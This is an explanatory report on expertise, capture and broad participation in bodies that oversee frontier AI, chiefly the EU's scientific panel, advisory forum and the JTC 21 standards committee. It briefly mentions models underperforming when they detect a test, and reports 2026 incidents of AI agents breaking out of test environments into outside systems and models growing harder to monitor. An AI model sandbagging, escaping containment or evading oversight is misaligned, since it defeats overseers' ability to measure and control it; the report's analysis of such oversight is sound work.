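# Expertise and Broad Participation in the Technical Bodies That Govern Frontier AI

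## What these bodies do, and why depth and breadth pull apart

Technical bodies are committees, panels and institutes that provide the expert judgments or technical rules on which public decisions rely. Several now deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and therefore with developers, the companies that build them. Members of these bodies need to understand the models in depth. Most people with that understanding work for a developer, used to work for one or may soon join one. Governments also expect the bodies to represent many countries and interests and to resist control by the industry. These expectations conflict in practice, largely because so few people understand the models well enough.

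A standards committee writes technical rules, such as how to test a system or what to document about it. Its members are usually delegates of national standards organisations, many of them company employees, and they work by consensus. Standards are formally voluntary but can have legal effect. In the EU, a product that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

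A scientific panel assesses evidence and advises. Its members normally serve part-time and as individuals. The United Nations panel on AI summarises research for governments, and the EU's scientific panel can also warn the regulator about a particular model, but neither panel decides what to do in response.

A government testing institute uses its own staff to run tests. The UK AI Security Institute and the US federal centre for testing AI models examine frontier models, often before release and by agreement with the developer. Their findings can lead a developer to change a model or a government to act, but the institutes do not license models.

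### Judging a single test result

Much of the evidence these bodies consider comes from model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves half the tasks in a test of cyberattack skill, and a new model solves 40%. The model is below the threshold, but whether that is reassuring depends on several things the score does not show.

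One is whether the testers pushed the model to its best performance. With more computing time for reasoning, better software tools or repeated attempts, the same model may do much better. If the model has a 40% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If it always solves the same 40% of tasks and always fails the rest, five attempts leave the score at 40%. A reviewer who sees only the headline figure cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. More effort does not always help, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 corrects an earlier statement that Fable 5 performed best at "max" effort on a test called Vending-Bench; it performed best at "high". A model that refuses a dangerous task fails it whether or not it has the skill,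 so the reviewer also has to ask whether the developer tested a version without safeguards.

The test may also have been in the model's training data, and memorised answers inflate the score. This error is on the safe side in a test of dangerous capability, because it overstates what the model can do. But if the test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, an inflated score makes the model look safer than it is. Only the developer can search the full training data for the test.

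The model may also have behaved differently because it was being tested, for example by performing below its ability when it detected the test. To check, a reviewer can compare scores on artificial tasks with scores on tasks that resemble ordinary use, or read the model's written reasoning for signs that it detected the test. Some further training on similar tasks can also help, because a sudden jump in the score would suggest hidden ability. None of these checks is conclusive, and most need access that the developer controls.

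Finally, the reviewer has to ask how uncertain the score is. For a proportion p measured on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). A score of 40% on 25 tasks has a standard error of about 0.098, so the 95% interval (roughly two standard errors on each side) runs from 21% to 59%, and the 50% threshold lies well inside it. On 400 tasks the interval would narrow to between 35% and 45%. Even then it would cover only chance in which tasks the testers picked, so a larger test does not correct for weak tools or a model that held back.

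People who can ask these questions and tell a good answer from an evasive one have usually built or tested such models recently.

### How quickly the knowledge ages

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for its new model, a more than sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. The other models scored in the same comparison ranged from 17.9% to 21.3%, so even an up-to-date reviewer could badly misjudge one current model by reasoning from another.

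The index measures paid work, not danger, and other abilities may change at different rates. But a specialist who gave up hands-on work in October 2025 would have known only agents that failed at nearly every commercial project. A member of the EU's scientific panel, whose term lasts two years, could see a change this large with almost half the term left.

A member who has served for several years knows the procedure, remembers how colleagues settled earlier borderline cases, and may recall which of a developer's assurances turned out to be empty. This knowledge stays useful far longer than knowledge of particular models, but does not replace it. Long service does not keep members current unless their work includes regular contact with new models.

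### What capture means

Regular contact with new models means regular contact with the companies that make them, which raises the worry that these companies will capture the public body, steering its decisions away from the public interest and towards the industry it oversees. The economic theory of capture goes back to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the weight limit on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where rail hauls were longer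 and trucks were less of a threat. The label "regulatory capture" came from others, and Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

Stigler worked backwards from who gained to what a rule was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners is bound to find some. They ask for three things before anyone claims capture:

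- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Suppose a standards committee drops a requirement for outside testing after company delegates object. If the delegates showed that no outside laboratory could run the test, and the committee agreed on the merits, that is ordinary influence and probably useful. A finding of capture would require evidence that the requirement served the public, that the new text serves it less well, and that the companies intended that result. The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed. That helps where a law sets clear aims, but many technical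 bodies in AI work under broad mandates or none.

The test is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common error at present. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, their concluding chapter in the same book, describes the weak evidence on capture as an open secret in the field. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Weak capture reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, while under strong capture the public would do better to abolish or replace the whole arrangement. Stigler expected industries to seek rules that keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced.

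Two other forms of capture matter more than bribery or lobbying for bodies made up of experts. One is information capture, a term from environmental law. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) uses it for control gained through an excess of information. US agencies must consider everything that interested parties submit, so a well-funded party can overwhelm a small staff with technical detail, sometimes without meaning to. Groups with less money drop out because they cannot afford to keep reading, and the agency loses their scrutiny.

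Technical bodies in AI more often have too little information than too much. They depend on industry for facts and skills, so the sense of "capture" that fits them best is the kind that arises from this dependence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how technology companies restrict access to the data that policy needs. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) adds that companies offer their own technical safety toolkits in ways that draw regulators towards voluntary standards and away from binding law. It does not claim that the toolkits fail to work. A committee that lacks its own methods may well adopt the toolkits because they are good, and adopt the companies' view of the problem along with them.

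In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's outlook, which can happen even if they neither depend on the industry nor take money from it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes three ways this happens: people trust members of what they see as their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people in their social circle. Experiments support each tendency in general. In one, researchers called some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. Kwak concedes that nobody is likely to isolate these effects inside a real agency, because an official who agrees with the industry can nearly always cite a respectable reason. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a shared outlook counts as capture only if companies deliberately cultivated it and it harmed the public. An AI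 specialist who trained in a developer's laboratory may have absorbed its assumptions without the developer intending it, and a form that asks about shareholdings will not reveal this.

### The evidence on AI companies

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of capture in AI policy, is now mainly of historical interest. It draws on 17 interviews that the lead author held in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, most of whom worked in the United States. The team asked which channels of influence mattered most, and did not approach anyone who was then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose models.

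| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Information overload, Wagner's mechanism | 1 |

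Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, which is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's barriers against competitors. One interviewee thought that companies might be deliberately slowing standards committees, and another said that companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where they know most. No one suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance. The sample was small and not random, and the counts reflect what experts believed was happening. At the time, no rules for general-purpose models were in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU.

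Later work uses documents instead of opinions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 possible US regulations and extracted the sources each one cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study found little support for the common assumption that public comments alone lead to information capture. But it did not trace whether any comment changed a rule, and counting citations can miss a developer's most valuable information, its unpublished test results. It also excludes private meetings, which produce no public comments.

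Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), take a much darker view and call capture an emergency. They defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own discussion forum and in 3% of the 75 sampled from Reuters. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. The study provides a good catalogue of tactics but, as the researchers acknowledge, does not measure how much capture occurs.

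### Long service, turnover and breadth

Nobody has measured how much AI companies influence the bodies that evaluate their models. Designers of those bodies still have to decide how long members should serve, and there are reasonable arguments for both longer and shorter terms.

Long tenure lets people learn a difficult job and then use what they have learned. Developers send the same lawyers and engineers back year after year, and a body of newcomers would have no memory of earlier dealings with them. Long tenure can also protect independence, because a member who expects to stay for a decade has less reason to please future employers than one who will be looking for work in eighteen months.

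The argument for turnover is old. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator. The older such a commission gets, he wrote, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter, which many writers have treated as proof of capture, shows only what one interested observer predicted. Kwak's three routes give the prediction a mechanism, since friendships and shared habits of thought grow with contact. Knowledge of AI models also goes stale, so term limits make room for people who know the current ones.

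But if most departing AI specialists join developers, shorter terms will increase movement from oversight into industry, and serving members will know they are likely to make the same move. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists from 2009 to the middle of 2010. He concludes that regulators and industry representatives are the same people at different stages of their careers. A cooling-off period, a required gap between working on oversight and working for a regulated company, slows the movement but makes recruitment harder. Wei and colleagues similarly warn that limits on movement between government and industry have to leave government with people who understand the technology. Rotation, which moves people between assignments on a schedule, can break up close relationships without making anyone leave, though it also reduces familiarity with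 the case at hand.

A committee could replace all its members every two years and still lack breadth, if each new group came from the same few companies in one country. Part of the case for breadth is legitimacy. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 distinct goals for AI regulation, including innovation, fairness and legal certainty. Technical experts can establish whether a model passed a test, but their expertise cannot settle which of those goals the test should serve or how much risk people in other countries should bear.

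A narrow group may also fail to look for some harms. One AI ethics researcher in the same study complained that the focus on text and image generation led people to overlook police, military and surveillance uses. People outside the industry also bring their own knowledge, such as the research and legal sources in Tran and colleagues' comments.

Broad participation takes time, and it lets in groups with interests other than the public's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies, universities and many others, any of whom might try to sway a central regulator. Participation may also change nothing. In 2003 a US banking regulator proposed to free national banks from many state laws and received more than 2,700 comment letters. Kwak recounts that most of the individually written letters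 opposed the plan and that the agency kept the core of it anyway.

Depth and breadth conflict most when a body has few seats and its papers are long. Each seat given to a consumer group or to a country without a frontier developer probably leaves one fewer for someone who can question a test result. As discussion grows more technical, members without the background or staff to follow it stop speaking, much as Wagner describes in environmental rulemaking. A handful of specialists can then make the decisions even when the membership is broad.

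We don't yet know how large these effects are in AI. The first government testing institutes date from late 2023 and the scientific panels are newer, so there are hardly any completed terms to compare and no long record of decisions to check against later events. Older institutions have both. Drug regulators have excluded experts with company ties and kept records of the votes, and researchers have measured how rotation affects the work of inspectors and auditors. Those fields change more slowly than frontier AI, so this evidence is probably a better guide to the risks of familiarity than to how quickly expertise becomes outdated.

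## The EU's scientific panel and advisory forum

The EU has separate bodies for technical expertise and broad participation. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and an advisory forum of 174 members from companies, universities and civil society. Both bodies advise on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and their members serve two-year terms. The forum covers the whole Act, while the panel, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), focuses on general-purpose AI models, the legal category that includes frontier models. The panel works mainly for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models.

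Employees of AI companies may sit on the forum but not on the panel. Companies therefore have a formal way to present their views, while the panel's advice on particular models comes from people who do not currently work for or contract with an AI company.

### The advisory forum

*The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the AI Act requires the forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among commercial members, small and larger firms. The European Commission chose the 174 members from more than 700 applications. Alongside them, the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity hold permanent seats, as do three European standards organisations, two of which run the committee writing standards for the Act. Ordinary members can serve at most four years, including one renewal.

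The forum gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, which represents national governments, asks for them. The Commission must also consult the forum when requesting new standards or drafting its own technical specifications. The forum cannot demand documents from a developer or start an investigation.

At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells predictive analytics, represents the commercial members. The AI Office presented subjects on which it wanted advice, and members split into small groups to discuss either AI companions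 or AI agents.

The balance of the membership is in dispute. ECNL, a civil society organisation with its own seat on the forum, counts 36 members representing registered non-profits, about 21% of the 174, in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). The legal test covers all non-commercial interests, which presumably include universities, so this count does not establish that the Commission broke the rule. Civil society groups would, however, lose any vote in which the other members opposed them. ECNL also complains that the Commission took nine months to choose the members after applications closed. During that time the EU was working, without the forum's advice, on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk uses of AI and on amendments to the Act itself.

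### What the scientific panel can do

The panel advises the AI Office on classifying models and helps develop methods for evaluating them. It also supports the national authorities that enforce the Act, and its members may carry out evaluations for the Commission. Its strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

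The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members prepare an alert. They may do so on their own initiative.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members approves it, which means 31 of the 60.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only once the alert is complete.
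4. The AI Office either closes the alert or uses its legal powers, which include requesting documents, evaluating the model and asking the developer to take measures. It must inform the AI Board before it acts.

An alert therefore obliges the AI Office to make a decision but lets the Office choose what to decide. If the Office acts, three panel members advise it, one as the rapporteur who leads the work and two as contributors.

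The panel cannot ask a developer directly for evidence to support an alert. A rapporteur must first win the support of 20 members, a third of the panel, and then show the AI Office that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers only what the task requires. The Office may refuse. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request, and only the rapporteur and the contributors, at most three people, may read the reply. This restriction protects trade secrets, but at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would have to come from members who had not seen the documents and were relying on colleagues who had.

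Only a rapporteur may request documents, and the Commission's side appoints rapporteurs. As the regulation is worded, members who start work on an alert on their own initiative, without an appointed rapporteur, have to rely on public evidence or on whatever they know from elsewhere and are free to use. They are also unpaid, because the Commission pays only rapporteurs and contributors on tasks that the AI Office has requested. Other members can claim travel costs. A professor with a secure salary can probably spend three weeks on an unpaid alert more easily than a researcher on short-term grants can.

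### The first six months

In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the scientific panel's qualified alerts from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. The Commission did not appoint the panel until two months before that period ended, so for ten months nobody could issue an alert.

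The panel's first urgent work followed a series of security incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), called this a real case of the conditions for losing control of AI coming together. By October the EU was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

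On 9 October the EU panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. It discussed loss-of-control incidents, monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. Virkkunen told Reuters the same day that existing rules could deal with rogue AI systems and that the panel's recommendations would inform the Commission's work on model assessments, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

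Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached its containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a subject discussed at the October meeting. This overlap is consistent with the panel having shaped the requests, but the Commission may have put the subject on the agenda because it already planned to ask about it.

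The AI Office did not need an alert to make these requests, and had already written to more than 30 AI companies in late August, before the special meeting. So far the panel has helped an active regulator ask better questions, which is useful but does not show whether the panel would push a reluctant regulator to act. The answers also come from the companies under examination. An open letter from several policy groups, which Uuk summarises, argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them.

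Some of that capacity may come from contractors. In March The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs that models are evading human oversight. One of the specialists was METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert.

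### Who the Commission chose

Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model evaluation and measuring computing power. The regulation calls for one to three members from each of the 30 countries of the European Economic Area (EEA), which are the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The minimum applies only if a qualified person from the country has applied and the panel can still cover the subjects it needs. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EEA countries, so a panel of 60 can include at most 12 other nationals.

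The European Commission's published list of panel members includes 11 people from outside the EEA: two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Each of the 30 EEA countries except Liechtenstein has at least one national on the panel. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have the maximum of three.

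Before the selection, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, criticised these quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He wrote that member states had pressed the Commission to include them. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone ready for the work, and urged the Commission to use the rule's exceptions. He wanted leading researchers on frontier models, independent evaluators, and people in their twenties and thirties who would do the work themselves on the panel. He cited as a precedent the vice-chairs of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, who had done much of the work on it.

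His worry about small countries is reasonable, but any loss of expertise from the quota is hard to see in the result. One national from each represented country accounts for 29 of the 60 seats. The other 31 went to second and third nationals and to people from outside the EEA. A seat that meets the quota also doesn't have to go to a weaker candidate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the only Irish member, and his colleagues nominated him as chair. The maximum of three may have excluded more expertise than the minimum of one, since the Commission could not appoint a fourth German or French expert, however good. Without the list of applicants, outsiders cannot tell whether it turned anyone away for this reason.

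Nationality is also a rough measure of breadth. The University of Cambridge lists five panel members who belong or used to belong to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto. Between them they count towards the places of Ireland, Italy, Spain, Austria and Finland, but they share a connection to one centre in Britain. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Mantas Mazeika, one of the two Lithuanians, works for the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Canadians, also co-chairs the United Nations panel.

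Some overlap was probably unavoidable, because few institutions study the risks of frontier models in depth. The members may well disagree with one another, but people who have trained and worked together can share assumptions about which risks deserve attention, and a nationality rule does little to correct for that. The rule does give each country a citizen on the panel, which may make the panel's advice easier for national governments to accept.

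### Independence without a cooling-off period

Panel members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, including many small firms as well as the frontier developers. During their term, members may not work for such a company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) extended the ban back to the date of application.

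Neither document sets a cooling-off period. A researcher could have left a developer in September 2025, applied the next day and joined the panel the following June. Miles Brundage, one of the two American members, left OpenAI in October 2024, less than a year before applications closed. A one-year cooling-off period, counted back from the deadline, would have excluded him, and the panel would have lost his knowledge of how a developer prepares for more capable models.

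Members may also join a developer the day after their term ends. Professional secrecy still applies to what they learned on the panel, but it does not limit whom they work for. Members must report upcoming activities while they serve, so they should declare a job they have already accepted, but they need not declare one they only hope to get.

The Commission relies on disclosure instead of a waiting period. The declaration form covers jobs, consultancy, advisory posts and research funding over the previous five years, along with the interests of close family. Applicants also had to list current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the panel's work, or holdings that carry at least 5% of the votes. The regulation does not specifically ban shareholdings. Officials review each form, and if they find a conflict they can reject the applicant or appoint them with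 restrictions. A restricted member keeps the seat but may have to miss certain meetings, give up drafting work, or recuse themselves from a particular discussion or vote.

This case-by-case treatment matters most for members from evaluation organisations. Many people who know how to test frontier models work for groups that developers hire or give special access to. The ban refers to the expert's own employment and contracts, so a researcher appears to remain eligible if only their organisation has a contract with a developer. The form asks about support to the applicant's research body, which should reveal such ties.

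The appointments suggest that the Commission does not treat this kind of work as disqualifying. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the German members, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. It is less clear whether he or any other member must stay out of decisions about a particular developer. The Commission must publish the members' declarations, which can reveal ties, but the form has no space for the officials' conclusions, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish restrictions.

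Recusal also raises the share of voting members who must support an alert. An alert needs a majority of the whole panel, and the regulation does not lower that number when members step aside. If ten of the 60 members recuse themselves because of ties to a developer, an alert about its model still needs 31 votes from the remaining 50, or 62% of those able to vote. A strict approach to conflicts of interest would therefore make it harder to issue alerts about the developers that work with the most outside evaluators.

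The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted a much stricter approach. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argues that AI companies have paid for so much academic and think-tank work that officials cannot manage the resulting conflicts of interest. It asks the Commission to admit only experts without conflicts to the panel and suggests considering the others for the forum. It also argues that developers could overturn decisions in court if the panel is not objectively impartial, as happened in a pharmaceutical case in March 2024. Zenner, by contrast, noted that the best people in the field often have some contact with industry through grants, testing contracts or policy work. He thought this acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

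They disagree partly about how many people understand frontier models well and have no connection to the companies that build them. ICCL expected the Commission to find enough such people among publicly funded academics. That is plausible for general expertise in AI, but much less so for recent, hands-on testing of unreleased models, since developers decide who gets access. The Commission does not appear to have answered either criticism publicly. It came closest in the guidance attached to its call, where it stated that a declared interest does not necessarily amount to a conflict.

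### Renewal and staggered terms

All 60 terms began in June 2026 and will end together in 2028. Members may renew without limit. The chair and vice-chair may renew only once in those posts, but can then stay on as ordinary members. If someone leaves early, the Commission normally picks a replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants it did not initially appoint. The replacement serves only the rest of the original term, so early departures do not stagger the end dates.

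How much experience the panel keeps at each renewal depends on how many members stay, which won't be known until 2028. Suppose 70% of eligible members renew each time. In 2028, 42 members would stay and 18 newcomers would join, and without a cap on terms the same would happen every two years. If the EU had limited panel members to two terms, as it did for the forum, the 42 who stayed in 2028 would all have to leave in 2030. Only the 18 who joined in 2028 could renew, and about 13 of them would.

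| Start of term | Members with at least one full term behind them, no cap | The same, with a two-term cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 42 | 42 |
| 2030 | 42 | 13 |
| 2032 | 42 | 33 |

In 2030, 47 of the capped panel's 60 members would be newcomers, because the cap is combined with a shared end date.

Staggered terms avoid this by ending on different dates, so that only part of a body changes at once. If each member served a single three-year term and a third of the terms ended each year, 20 of the 60 members would be replaced annually. Even just after a change, the other 40 would have served for at least a year. To start the cycle, a third of the first members would serve for one year and another third for two.

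Under that arrangement, everyone would leave after three years, and the Commission would have to find 20 new experts a year. Under the present rules, if 70% renewed, it would need 18 every two years, or an average of nine a year. With so few qualified people in the field, more than doubling the number of recruits could lower their quality. But faster turnover would also bring in more people with recent experience of the models, a benefit not included in the table.

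The EU could also keep renewable two-year terms and have half of them end each year. If 70% of the members whose terms ended renewed, nine of those 30 would leave, and 51 of the 60 members would have at least a year's experience. But the Commission would have to run a selection every year, and the first one took more than eight months from the closing date to the appointments.

Unlimited renewal may weaken members' independence, because the Commission appoints them and the regulation lists no separate criteria for renewing them. A member who wants another term has some reason not to press an alert that the AI Office would find inconvenient. The Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but a member can guess what the Office would prefer without being told. A single, non-renewable term would remove the incentive to hold back. Either form of staggering would require the Commission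 to amend the regulation, which currently fixes every term at two years.

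## The European standards committee for AI

The AI Act also relies on Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which employees of AI companies can join. The committee writes the standards that add technical detail to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in June 2021. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. The EU has to publish the interests of everyone on its scientific panel, but nobody publishes a list of JTC 21's experts or their employers.

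JTC 21 deals with frontier models only when a company builds a high-risk system on top of one. A code of practice covers the models themselves. The committee has the same problem as the scientific panel in finding people who are both knowledgeable and independent, but it takes almost the opposite approach. It admits the industry, and the EU pays some of the other participants to help them keep up.

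### What a company gains by following a standard

Many of the Act's requirements are general. For example, once a company has reduced the risks of a high-risk system, the remaining risk has to be "acceptable", but the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

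When a standard is ready, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, any company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which holds unless someone shows that its system doesn't comply with the law. A company can ignore the standard, but it then has to prove in another way that it complies.

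For most high-risk systems, the company itself does the assessment the law requires before sale. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, pointed this out in *Bias baked in* (January 2025). Self-assessment makes the wording of the standards especially important, because often no outsider will check the system before it reaches the market.

Following a standard does not guarantee a good result. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told the Observatory that a company could complete every prescribed step for finding and correcting bias in its data and still sell a harmful system. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, accepted that standards tend to regulate process more than outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

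### From blank page to vote

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, usually after paying a membership fee. They draft standards in five working groups, where they represent themselves and their employers rather than their countries. An editor maintains the text, and a convenor runs the group and decides when it has reached consensus.

Work on a new standard often begins with an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy on the subject can submit it, which Shrishak says allows them to frame the discussion for everyone else. They have good reason to submit it, because a standard that resembles their existing policy costs them little to follow. A consumer group has no such policy, so it has to write a proposal from scratch or respond to someone else's.

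JTC 21 may not be writing its standards from scratch. ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, have their own AI committee, SC 42. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. In a progress chart that JTC 21 released in autumn 2024, more than a third of the planned European standards closely resembled international ones. The Observatory found named editors for seven of the international texts, and six of the seven worked for companies.

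The choice of starting text caused a long dispute over quality management. ISO and IEC already had a standard for this, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. An expert who sat on both committees told the Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it. Others objected that it covers how an organisation runs itself, while the Act regulates products. Its concept of risk was also unsuitable because it concerned harm to the organisation's own aims, not to people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission agreed and ruled that the standard could not satisfy the Act.

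JTC 21 eventually went through the international text line by line and departed from it where the Act required something different. The argument held up the work for more than a year. In October 2025 the working group agreed unanimously on its own draft, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which produces the newsletter for the committee.)

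This was not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the companies did not get the text they wanted. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected the companies of causing the delay on purpose, to keep the work at the international level. Nobody has produced evidence of that intent, and a company that simply preferred one worldwide standard would have made much the same arguments.

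Once a first draft is written, it goes out for comments, and people with more time have an advantage at this stage. In late 2025 the group working on risk management was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told the Observatory that collecting feedback and participating actively in meetings is a full-time job. Large companies can pay someone to do it, but many academics and campaigners have to fit it around other work. Experts also typically pay for their own travel and hotels.

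A finished draft goes to Public Enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, and the national bodies vote on the draft. A second, Formal Vote normally follows on the revised text. Each national body decides its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members, so influence over a vote begins at home. Where membership lists exist, the Observatory found that industry held more than half the places:

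- In France, civil society had 4% of the committee and academics and researchers 18%.
- In the United Kingdom, which still takes part in European standards work, two of the 89 members came from civil society.
- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry.

A committee with many members can also have only a few who do the work. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people actively follow it and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, one company that can spare an engineer for several months may have more influence than a dozen members who attend when they can.

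The Commission has the last word on the standards but does not draft them. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards, but has kept the assessment of AI standards in-house. Ernst & Young also works for companies in the industry and had people on JTC 21. Doing the assessment itself gives the Commission some protection against information capture, provided that its staff can judge the technical content as well as its fit with the law.

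### Two counts of the membership

There is no official breakdown of who belongs to JTC 21. Two unofficial counts point in opposite directions.

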